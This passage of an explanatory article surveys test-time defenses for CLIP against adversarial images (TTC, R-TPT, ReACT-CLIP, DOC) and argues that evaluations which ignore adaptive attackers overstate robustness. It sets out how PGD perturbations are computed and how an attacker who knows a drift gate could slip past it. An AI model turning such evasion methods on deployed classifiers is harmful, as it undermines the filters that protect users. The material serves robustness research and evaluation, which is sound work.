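# Test-time defenses for CLIP against adversarial images, and how to tell whether they work

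## How CLIP classifies images, how it is attacked, and why people defend it without retraining

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. People use it to sort images into categories for which they have no labeled examples. Larger models such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, use CLIP's image encoder to process them. Like nearly all neural networks, CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial images, which an attacker has changed imperceptibly so that the network picks the wrong category.

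There are two broad ways to protect CLIP. Adversarial fine-tuning retrains its image encoder on attacked images. A test-time defense leaves the weights (the numbers CLIP learned in training) unchanged and acts only when CLIP classifies an image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) presented its method as the first test-time defense for CLIP. Ten months later, the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) listed six. It is hard to tell whether such a defense works. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that researchers got around earlier test-time defenses for conventional image classifiers by designing attacks specifically for them. A defense may therefore give no protection against an attacker who knows about it, even if it stops attackers who don't.

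### Choosing a class by similarity

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors of the same length, called embeddings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs from the web. This training pulled the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

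To classify an image, the user writes one short text per candidate class, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a wolf.", and picks the class whose text lies closest to the image. This is zero-shot classification: CLIP needs no training on the task, only the names of the classes. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x and g(tₖ) for the embedding of the text for class k. Then

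sₖ = f(x) · g(tₖ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(tₖ)‖)

and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. Radford and colleagues let the network learn τ but capped 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot go below 0.01, which is the value in use.

Such a low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose a photo of a dog has similarity 0.28 to the dog text and 0.25 to the wolf text, and these are the only two classes. Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 gives 28 and 25. Since e³ is about 20, CLIP assigns about 95% to "dog" and 5% to "wolf", based on a similarity gap of only 0.03. An attacker who lowers the first similarity by 0.016 and raises the second by the same amount flips the label, with about 55% for "wolf". Changing each by 0.03 instead swaps the two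 similarities, and CLIP then assigns about 95% to "wolf".

A small movement of the image embedding is enough to change the predicted class. When all vectors have length 1, moving the image embedding changes the gap between two classes only through the movement's component along the difference of the two text embeddings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) uses this relation. If the dog and wolf texts have a cosine similarity of, say, 0.8, that difference has length 0.63. A gap of 0.03 then puts the image 0.03/0.63, or about 0.05, from the boundary between the classes, and turning the embedding less than three degrees in the right direction moves it across.

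### Finding the perturbation

An attacker who could change an image without limit could always get it misclassified, so researchers limit the change. This limit, called the perturbation budget or epsilon (ε), is the most the attacker may change any single color value. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows one level up or down. Most work on CLIP uses budgets between 1/255 and 4/255. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible but say an attentive viewer might notice 4/255.

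The attacker can change every value in the image by one level at once. CLIP's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 values. To a first approximation, the attacker can shift the gap between two classes by the budget times the sum of the slopes. A slope is how much the gap changes per unit change in one value, ignoring sign and with values scaled from 0 to 1. With a budget of 1/255, closing a gap of 0.03 takes an average slope of only about 0.00005.

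The standard tool for finding a good combination of changes is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the center of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker picks a loss L that is high when the model is wrong, usually the cross-entropy, −log of the probability of the true class y. Each step then computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

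where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

With a budget of 4 levels, a color value that was 120 in the original image must stay between 116 and 124. In this example, a random start and a few earlier steps have brought it to 123.6. The gradient there is +0.002, so a higher value raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so with a step size of 1 it adds a full level and reaches 124.6. Because this is outside the budget, the projection sets the value to 124. If the gradient had been −0.002, the value would have dropped to 122.6 and needed no projection. PGD updates all 150,528 values at once, and PGD-10 repeats this step ten times.

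The temperature also affects the attack's direction, because the cross-entropy gradient pushes the image toward each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. At τ = 0.01, nearly all of the push goes toward the closest wrong classes. If an implementation omits the temperature, a thousand classes get almost equal probabilities, and the attack pushes toward all of them at once, which is poorly suited to crossing the nearest decision boundary. The softmax formula in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* omits the temperature, so anyone reproducing an attack from the formulas should check whether the code includes it.

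Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the model's confidence is very high. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (one with cross-entropy, one with a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's scores), another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They tested more than 50 published models, and robustness was lower under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. They propose it as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

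Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. For plain CLIP, Xing and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 61.5% over 16 datasets and a robust accuracy of 2.7% under PGD-10 at 1/255. At 4/255, robust accuracy drops to about 0.1%.

Robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack misses some images that would fool the model, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's real robustness.

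### Retraining, and what it costs

The older defense is to train the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a min–max problem, in which an inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training CLIP from scratch this way would take a great deal of compute, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained model instead, normally changing only the image encoder.

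Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach for CLIP in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Their method, TeCoA, makes adversarial versions of the training images with PGD and trains the encoder to match them to the text of the correct class. The robustness carries over to datasets not used in fine-tuning. They reported an average robustness gain of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

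TeCoA's loss uses only the class texts of its training set, and Schlarmann and colleagues argue that nothing in that loss stops the encoder from distorting embeddings for other classes. Later methods try to keep the encoder close to the original. PMG-AFT, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, adds two penalties to the TeCoA loss. One applies when predictions on attacked images differ from those of the original CLIP, and the other when predictions differ between the attacked and clean versions of an image. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or texts. It minimizes the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If that distance reached zero, the new encoder would embed clean images exactly as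 the original did.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets, with a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. The left half comes from Xing and colleagues, who fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The right half comes from Cui and colleagues, who used ImageNet itself and added their own method, TRAG.

| Model | TinyImageNet: clean | TinyImageNet: robust | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: robust |
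|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 65.6 | – |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 | 56.3 | 38.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 42.7 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 | 61.9 | 38.7 |
| TRAG | – | – | 63.7 | 44.4 |

On the left, TeCoA loses 21 points of clean accuracy and gains 24 points of robust accuracy. The loss is much larger on some individual datasets, such as Food101, a set of pictures of dishes, where clean accuracy falls from 84% to 30%. On TinyImageNet, the encoder's new training set, clean accuracy rises from 58% to 71%, a clear sign that the encoder has overfitted to it.

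The right half shows smaller drops in clean accuracy. The two studies share 14 of their 16 datasets, and clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so the drops can be roughly compared. TeCoA loses 9 points instead of 21, FARE loses fewer than 4 and TRAG about 2. Papers on test-time defenses often quote figures like those on the left as the accuracy lost to retraining, and a reader who sees only those will underrate fine-tuning. But the loss grows with the perturbation budget, and at 4/255, TRAG loses 11 points of clean accuracy and reaches a robust accuracy of only 22%.

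Researchers who have tried both routes have not settled on one. Songlong Xing, first author of the 2025 paper, argued that people should use adversarial fine-tuning sparingly on large pre-trained models. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a fine-tuning method that trains on a million captioned web images with CLIP's original loss. They described fine-tuning as still the most straightforward and effective way to make such models robust.

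Fine-tuning CLIP to resist attacks lowers its accuracy, which matters most to people whose images look nothing like ImageNet. It also changes the embeddings that other systems depend on. When Schlarmann and colleagues swapped a TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 into LLaVA, its average score on clean images over four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 61.6. With FARE, which they built for such swaps, the score still fell to 71.1. These are better reasons to leave the weights alone than the computation required, which is the reason papers give most readily. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and it is done once, whereas a test-time defense adds work to every image. A test-time defense can sit in front of the classifier and leave the encoder unchanged for every other use.

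### What a test-time defense changes

A defender can intervene at several points between the input image and the final label without changing CLIP's weights. The most useful way to sort these methods is by where they intervene.

Some defenses change the image's pixels. Test-time counterattacks (TTC), from Xing and colleagues, add a second perturbation meant to undo the attacker's. Xing and colleagues also adapted two older methods from conventional classifiers, and both perturb the image again. Anti-adversary strengthens the model's current top class, while Hedge Defense raises the loss with respect to all classes together.

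Other defenses change which altered copies of the image, called views, CLIP classifies. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies crops and mirror images and combines the results. Xing and colleagues tested a version with nine views. The hope is that a perturbation fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels will do less harm to the copies.

A defense can also replace the fixed prompt words "A photo of a" with a few adjustable vectors, which it feeds to the text encoder and tunes for each incoming image. The image has no label at test time, so the tuning needs a goal that doesn't depend on one. According to Fu and Zhang, R-TPT makes the prediction for each view as confident as possible. TAPT also tunes a second set of vectors on the image side and tries to bring the statistics of attacked images closer to those of clean ones.

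The last place a defense can intervene is the embedding, after the encoder has run. Fu and Zhang list three methods that do this. AOM adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image, uses the result as an anchor, and looks for a path in embedding space toward cleaner samples. CLIPure purifies the image embedding by moving it toward embeddings that a model scores as normal. COLA maps the image embedding into the space spanned by the class texts, then matches image and text features there.

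The categories can overlap. R-TPT tunes a prompt and then weights the views by their estimated reliability, so *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes it as a combination of prompt updates and view aggregation.

Papers also group these defenses differently. Fu and Zhang reserve the term "training-free" for methods that change only the image or the embeddings. They classify R-TPT and TAPT separately, as test-time adaptation, because these fit new parameters to each image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which proposes a newer defense and compares it with R-TPT, TTC and TTE, calls them all test-time defenses. Both usages are reasonable, since none of these methods changes CLIP's own weights. The distinction still matters to anyone who attacks or runs one of these defenses, because a tuned prompt makes the class embeddings depend on the incoming image, so the classifier differs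 slightly from image to image.

Some training-free defenses still optimize each image at test time. In the set-up of Xing and colleagues at 1/255, TTC takes up to two gradient steps on the pixels of each image, Anti-adversary takes two and Hedge Defense takes twenty. TTE takes none and runs the encoder on nine views of the image.

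## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

The attack used to measure robust accuracy depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. A fine-tuned encoder's weights are the whole defense, and researchers normally assume the attacker has them. A test-time defense adds operations around CLIP, so evaluators must also decide whether the attacker knows about those operations. The papers that introduced the best-known test-time defenses assume that the attacker doesn't.

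### Four levels of knowledge

The least informed attacker has no copy of the model and can only send images to the system and look at the answers. Square Attack works this way, trying random changes to an image and keeping those that bring the system closer to a mistake. The defender can use robust accuracy measured this way to judge whether an outsider with an account could fool the service within a given number of queries. Because the defense influences every answer, the attack responds to it even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

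Another attacker has downloaded CLIP and can compute its gradients, but doesn't know that the deployed copy has a defense. This attacker submits images meant to fool CLIP without the defense. Robust accuracy under this defense-unaware attack is the share of those images that the defended system classifies correctly.

An attacker who knows both the weights and the defense can attack the complete system, which makes the attack adaptive. Many defenses make random choices, such as which noise to add or where to crop, that the attacker usually can't predict. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that works for most random draws. Robust accuracy against this attacker measures how well the system will resist attacks once its design is public, but it normally assumes a single try. If a perturbation fools the system on 10% of draws, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of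 succeeding at least once.

The best-informed attacker also knows the random draws, for example because the defender fixed the random seed to make results reproducible. The defended system is then a deterministic function, and robust accuracy measures how much protection remains without unpredictability.

Write D(x, r) for the class that the defended system picks for image x with random draws r, and y for the correct class. Let δ be a perturbation within the budget, and δ_CLIP the one that the attacker computed on plain CLIP. For one image, the chance of a correct answer is

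- defense unknown: Pᵣ[ D(x + δ_CLIP, r) = y ]
- defense known, draws unknown: min over δ of Pᵣ[ D(x + δ, r) = y ]
- defense and draws known: the average over r of min over δ of 1[ D(x + δ, r) = y ]

No value is higher than the one before it, because an attacker who knows the defense can still use δ_CLIP if they find nothing better, and one who knows the random draws can choose a different perturbation for each draw. Suppose there are two equally likely seeds, and perturbation A fools the system only with the first seed and B only with the second. An attacker who doesn't know the seed succeeds half the time with either perturbation, while one who knows it can always choose the perturbation that works.

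This order holds for the best possible attack at each level. Real attacks are searches that can fail, so a badly built adaptive attack may do less damage than a defense-unaware one. Query-only attacks don't fit neatly into the order, because the attacker knows less about CLIP but gets feedback from the defense.

### What researchers have assumed

In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed their adversarial images on CLIP before the defense adapted it. They argue that this matches real applications better, because attackers rely on open-source models and don't know which algorithm the victim runs.

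Xing and colleagues give the attacker full access to the weights and gradients of the deployed model, but not to the operations that the user adds at test time. At 1/255, they measured an average robust accuracy of 39.2% for TTC and 28.8% for PMG-AFT, but the attacker knew the whole system only in the PMG-AFT test, because PMG-AFT is a fine-tuned encoder with no test-time operations to hide. When they add TTC to a FARE encoder, robust accuracy rises from 20.0% to 33.9%. The attacker targets the bare FARE encoder both times, so the gain shows only that TTC disrupts some of the images made for that encoder. In an appendix they describe how to build an attack that takes TTC into account, but they give no results for it.

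In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan propose a gate that adds strong noise to an image, measures how far the embedding moves, and switches on a defense such as TTC only if the movement exceeds a threshold. They compute their attacks on plain CLIP and call this a realistic deployment scenario. They also argue that this is appropriate because the gate uses noise only for detection, while the defenses behind it work on the original image. This second reason is weak, because the gate decides whether the defense runs. In their tests, it sent about 90% of clean images to plain CLIP. An attacker who knows about the gate can look for a perturbation that fools plain CLIP and also keeps the movement below the threshold, so that the defense never switches on. Measuring how often such perturbations exist requires an adaptive attack.

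Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) state the assumption in the most detail in *ReACT-CLIP*. Their attacker has the encoder's weights, the class names and the prompt templates, but doesn't know whether there is a defense, let alone its noise levels or thresholds. They chose this setting to make their results comparable with earlier work, and list six defenses that share it, including TTC, AOM and R-TPT. They also see the setting as symmetric, since the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. But an attacker can read the paper, which gives the defense's settings and links to the code, while a defender can't learn the budget in advance.

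This assumption is common in other papers too. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which proposes another counterattack, assumes the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know about any test-time defense.

Even "knows the weights" can be ambiguous when a defense changes them. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a test-time defense, but the method edits one layer of CLIP so that adversarial images produce a strong signal in a direction the defender has chosen. The paper's threat model limits the size of the perturbation and states what the defender may do, but doesn't specify whether the attacker has the original weights or the edited ones. This makes a large difference because the edit adds a matrix that is the product of two vectors, one for the direction that triggers the signal and one for the direction in which it appears. Anyone with the edited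 weights can subtract the public original weights and recover both directions.

### Why a stronger optimizer does not make an attack adaptive

Researchers often try to make their evaluation more convincing by using a stronger attack. Jiang and colleagues, who introduce the defense DOC in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), describe AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack as "stronger attacks". Carlini–Wagner replaces the cross-entropy loss with one based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Kim and Um, who introduce MAC in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), use 100-step PGD and call it strong. Malik and colleagues test ReACT-CLIP with 100-step PGD, ten-step Carlini–Wagner, and AutoAttack, all computed on undefended CLIP.

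These attacks are better at making plain CLIP fail, but ten steps of PGD at 4/255 already leave it with almost no correct answers. More steps can make CLIP more confident in its wrong answers, but that doesn't mean the defended system will also be wrong.

A defense might blur each image before CLIP classifies it. PGD run on plain CLIP might produce a fine checkerboard pattern, which the blur would remove. Ninety more steps would make the checkerboard more effective against plain CLIP, but the blur would still remove it. An attacker who computed gradients through the blur would look for coarser patterns from the first step.

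Malik and colleagues' results show this mismatch. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine datasets under PGD-100. Besides the defenses already named, it includes Defend-CLIP, which applies AOM's correction only to suspicious images, and SS-TPT, which tunes the prompt.

| Defense | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 31.5 | 31.3 | 4.1 |
| DOC | 43.1 | 43.0 | 4.3 |
| MAC | 27.9 | 48.6 | 9.0 |
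| AOM | 57.6 | 61.1 | 12.6 |
| Defend-CLIP | 44.7 | 58.0 | 9.8 |
| SS-TPT | 58.1 | 41.1 | 18.2 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 59.0 | 63.7 | 64.3 |

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can also use any image allowed at 1/255, so a defense's real robust accuracy can't be higher at the larger budget. Yet four of the seven defenses score higher at 4/255 than at 1/255. An attacker with the larger budget could cut MAC's accuracy by more than 20 points by submitting the images made for the smaller one. ReACT-CLIP also scores higher at 16/255 than at 1/255. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so their defense leaves some attacked images uncorrected. An attacker could exploit this, but wouldn't discover it by running more attack steps on plain CLIP.

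The additional attacks do support a narrower claim, that the defense works against more than just images found by a short search with one particular loss. At 4/255, ReACT-CLIP keeps 59.7% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 60.8% under AutoAttack.

An attack's name can also mislead. *Beyond False Stability* includes results for EOT-PGD, which uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to average gradients over many random draws. People use EOT against defenses that make random choices, but the paper's stated protocol is to attack base CLIP, which makes none. If the EOT-PGD test followed that protocol, the averaging gave the attacker no information about how the defense responds to its own noise. Readers who see EOT in a results table should therefore check which model supplied the gradients. Square Attack requires no knowledge of the defense, but it tests the defense only if the evaluator runs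 it on the defended system.

### Can a defense stay secret?

The argument for the weaker assumption starts from how people deploy CLIP. Few can afford to train such a model, so many choose from a small range of open versions, as Sheng and colleagues point out. An attacker can download the same versions and has a good chance of having the right one. The attacker can't see the rest of the pipeline, which runs on someone else's server, but may not need to know it exactly. Sheng and colleagues made adversarial images of textures with six different prompt templates, including "a toy" and "art of the", and plain CLIP remained vulnerable to them.

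Some attackers also reuse one image against many systems. For example, someone who posts an altered picture online to get past many content filters can't tailor it to each one. If that attacker has not considered defenses at all, defense-unaware accuracy is the right measure.

These are good reasons to report defense-unaware accuracy, but not to report it alone. There are only a few published defenses, just as there are only a few open models. The code for R-TPT, TTC and ReACT-CLIP is public. Malik and colleagues ran the competing defenses with the recommended settings, using official code where it was available, and an attacker can do the same. An attacker who can't tell which defense a system uses can optimize one image against several at once, and has even more reason to do so if they plan to reuse the image.

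Hiding the pipeline helps only if the attacker learns little from the output. If the service returns a label, the attacker can see that an image failed and submit another designed to beat a different defense. The attacker can also use the labels to run query-only attacks, which don't require identifying the defense.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Only the key needs to stay secret, and users can easily replace it. This works because there are too many possible keys to guess.

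A test-time defense has little that could serve as a secret key. The defender could hide the settings, but often only a narrow range of them works well. For example, TTC uses a threshold to select which images to counterattack, and Xing and colleagues set it to 0.2. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 39.2% to 18.1%, and raising it to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%. An attacker who guesses 0.2 is therefore unlikely to be far off. Fresh random draws are more like a key, because the defender can make new ones for every image. That is a good reason to hide the draws from the attacker in an adaptive test, but not to hide the defense itself.

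Kerckhoffs's rule is compatible with some attackers not knowing everything, and a secret defense may stop careless attackers for a long time. But the defender can't tell when the secret has got out, and has no estimate of how accurate the model will be once it has.

### How well attacks transfer

The benefit of keeping a defense secret depends on transfer, meaning how often an image made against one system also fools another. If images made against one defense usually defeated the others, hiding which one was in use would help little.

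Results from Sheng and colleagues suggest how much a mismatch between the attacked encoder and the tested one can matter, even without a test-time defense. They list what appears to be the same TeCoA encoder in two comparisons, with identical clean accuracy on all eight datasets (33.4% on average) and the same attack budget of 4/255. Its average robust accuracy is 13.1% in one comparison and 32.2% in the other. The lower figure most likely comes from attacks on the TeCoA encoder itself and the higher one from images made on plain CLIP. If so, the attacks computed on plain CLIP lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, compared with 20 for attacks on the TeCoA encoder. Fine-tuning would then have made the plain-CLIP attacks mostly ineffective, but an attacker with the fine-tuned weights could compute new ones.

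Changing the prompt gave much less protection in the test with six templates. This is plausible because a new prompt doesn't change the image encoder, so the perturbation still moves the image embedding in the same way.

Neither result shows whether an image made against TTC would also defeat R-TPT. Nor can the main evaluations of R-TPT, TTC, drift gating and ReACT-CLIP, because they use adversarial images computed without any test-time defense in place. The PGD-100 results are only weak evidence that attacks may transfer best between defenses that share a component. Keeping the perturbation to 1/255 works better than using 4/255 against MAC, AOM, Defend-CLIP and ReACT-CLIP, makes almost no difference against TTC and DOC, and works much worse against SS-TPT. Three of the defenses in the first group, AOM, Defend-CLIP and ReACT-CLIP, correct the embedding using an average over noisy copies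 of the image.

To test this directly, researchers would make adversarial images against each defense and run them through all the others. Anyone who plans to rely on a secret defense should at least test it on images made adaptively against the published defenses it most resembles.

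## Perturbing the image again: counterattacks

An attacker who targets plain CLIP fits a perturbation to one exact image, so a second perturbation from the defender may break it. Modest random noise helps little. When Xing and colleagues added noise of up to 4/255 to images attacked at 1/255, average robust accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 3.9%. A counterattack instead uses CLIP's gradients to choose the second perturbation. The defender doesn't know the correct class, which makes it hard to decide what objective to optimize.

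Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, the two older methods that Xing and colleagues adapted to CLIP, perturb the image to change the class scores. Anti-adversary strengthens the current top class, which makes sense while the prediction is still correct. After a successful attack, however, the top class is wrong, and there is little reason to expect that strengthening it will restore the correct one. Average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 12.0% at 1/255 and 0.5% at 4/255.

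Hedge Defense instead raises the cross-entropy loss summed over all classes:

δ = argmax Σₖ −log pₖ(x + δ)

This counterattack relies on the observation that, in conventional classifiers, the loss surface is smoother around the correct class, so the same perturbation should weaken a wrong class more than the correct one. On CLIP it reached 13.8% accuracy at 1/255 and 1.2% at 4/255. It was originally applied to adversarially trained classifiers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it works on those models.

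### How TTC chooses its perturbation

TTC ignores the classes and pushes the image embedding away from wherever it currently is:

δ = argmax ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no color value changing by more than 4/255

The idea is that an attack has trapped the embedding in a bad region, and that CLIP's encoder is good enough to move it to a better one once it escapes. The formula doesn't direct the embedding toward the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues had used the same objective for an attack that needs no labels, so running TTC on a clean image attacks it. TTC therefore needs a gate, a test that decides which images to counterattack.

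The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ⁰, with every color value changing by up to 4 levels in either direction.
2. Measure the drift ratio τ = ‖f(x + δ⁰) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, which is how far the noise moved the embedding relative to its length.
3. If τ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify x + δ⁰.
4. Otherwise, take N gradient steps from δ⁰ that increase the distance, projecting back into the budget each time. Then classify the image with a weighted average of all the perturbations from δ⁰ to δᴺ added to it.

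The random start is also necessary for the optimization, because with no perturbation the distance is zero, its minimum, and the gradient there gives no useful direction. As a side effect, TTC never classifies the original image, since even an image that passes the gate keeps its random noise.

The weights in the last step are

wⱼ = exp(βj) / Σᵢ exp(βi), for i from 0 to N

With N = 2 and β = 2, the three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 54.60, which add up to 62.99. The random start gets a weight of 0.016, the first step 0.117 and the second 0.867. If one color value changes by +3, +1 and −2 levels in the three perturbations, its final change is about −1.57 levels. For any larger N, the last step still gets a weight of about 0.865. β has little effect on robust accuracy, which rose from 35.1% to 39.7% as β went from 0.5 to 3.

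The gate matters far more. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan ran TTC with and without the gate on a larger CLIP model whose clean accuracy was 76.1%. Clean accuracy fell to 21.3% when every image was counterattacked, but only to 61.7% with the gate. Robust accuracy was about 70% either way.

### False stability

The gate depends on the claim that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". They measured τ on 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, using PGD to make the attacked versions. The embeddings of attacked images moved unusually little with noise of 1/255 or 4/255, but their drift rose disproportionately with stronger noise. Earlier work on Hedge Defense, however, had found that attacked images were more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.

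Their explanation starts from a first-order approximation. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the color values, then for small noise n

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J(x)n

and the drift is about ‖J(x)n‖. The gradient that PGD follows is the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding, multiplied by J. Xing and colleagues argue that PGD therefore carries the image along the path where J responds most strongly. Random noise points equally in all directions and has only a tiny component along that path, so they conclude that it moves the attacked image less than the clean one.

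This argument has a gap, because random noise has only a tiny component along any particular direction at a clean image too. For independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the average squared drift under the same approximation is

E‖Jn‖² = (ε²/3) · (the sum of the squared entries of J)

This formula doesn't include the direction the attacker took. Attacked images can be more stable on average only if J is smaller overall where the attack ends, and following the gradient of the loss doesn't guarantee that. The measurements are better evidence for false stability than the derivation.

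The argument also assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of plain CLIP's classification loss for several steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack is similar enough that TTC keeps 38.2% robust accuracy against it at 1/255. But an attacker who optimizes a different objective, or stops as soon as the label flips, may not push the image into a falsely stable region. An attacker who knows about the gate can also search for images whose drift exceeds 0.2.

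### What TTC recovers and what it costs

TTC averaged 39.2% robust accuracy with two counterattack steps against 1/255 attacks computed on plain CLIP. At 4/255 it reached 20.6% with five steps, while random noise gave no protection. Results at 1/255 ranged from 76.7% on STL10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, to 7.1% on Country211, where the task is to guess which country a photo was taken in. TTC's 52.9% on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, is about what guessing would give, but plain CLIP gets only 52.0% of the clean images right.

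Xing and colleagues increased the number of steps because they knew the attack was stronger. They recommend no more than three steps when the defender doesn't know the attack's strength, as is the case in practice. The figure for 4/255 therefore applies to a defender who has prepared for that attack budget and accepts the drawbacks of the extra steps on every clean image.

The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

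| Dataset | Plain CLIP | TTC, 2 steps | TTC, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet | 59.7 | 49.4 | 34.0 |
| OxfordPets | 87.4 | 83.4 | 64.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5 | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR10 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The average loss looks small partly because EuroSAT gains more than ten points, and random noise alone produces the same gain. Without EuroSAT, the average loss is 2.6 points with two steps and 6.6 with five.

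TTC's drift threshold of 0.2 doesn't suit both CIFAR10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR10, TTC's clean accuracy matches that of random noise to two decimal places, however many steps it takes, so the gate evidently stopped the counterattack on nearly all clean images. On ImageNet, random noise lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point, so nearly all of TTC's loss comes from clean images that drifted by less than 0.2 and received a counterattack.

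### Why the successors' figures don't line up

Five later methods are meant to improve on TTC by changing the direction of the push, the signal that triggers it or the strength of the correction. Each paper also includes its own run of TTC, so results in the table below can be compared fairly within a row but not between rows. All attacks use PGD on CLIP without the test-time defense, and accuracies are averages in percent.

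| New method | CLIP encoder | Datasets | Steps, budget | Robust: TTC → new | Clean: TTC → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 10, 4/255 | 21.2 → 31.0 | 55.6 → 58.3 |
| Drift gating with TTC | ViT-L/14 | 8 | 100, 4/255 | 69.7 → 69.6 | 61.7 → 73.2 |
| MAC | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 100, 4/255 | 6.8 → 45.2 | 56.6 → 58.7 |
| ReACT-CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 12 | 10, 4/255 | 23.3 → 61.0 | 62.6 → 65.4 |
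| Backdoor as Probe | ViT-B/16 | 16 | 10, 1/255 | 24.5 → 52.3 | 55.0 → 61.1 |

TTC's robust accuracy ranges from 6.8% to 69.7%, and the choice of datasets doesn't explain that range. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um also tested a ViT-L/14 encoder on the same eight datasets as the drift-gating study, with the same number of attack steps and the same budget. They got 4.3% for TTC, compared with 69.7% in the drift-gating study.

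The two encoders had different training data, and the defense had different settings. Kim and Um used TTC's defaults. In *Beyond False Stability*, the counterattack took five steps, and the gate measured drift with noise of 2/255 instead of 4/255. Weaker noise moves embeddings less, so fewer attacked images would cross the 0.2 threshold and miss the counterattack. This may account for much of the gap. In any case, a large reported gain over TTC may partly reflect how badly TTC's defaults suited the test.

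### More varied directions: DOC

In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang and colleagues start from a mismatch in TTC. The attacker moved the image to raise the classification loss, while the defender moves it to increase a distance, so the steepest way out of the bad region isn't necessarily the way back. DOC, short for Directional Orthogonal Counterattack, adds some randomness to the search. Let g be the gradient of the distance, scaled to length 1, and let r⊥ be a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Each step computes

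d = g + λr⊥

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)d

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(mₜ) )

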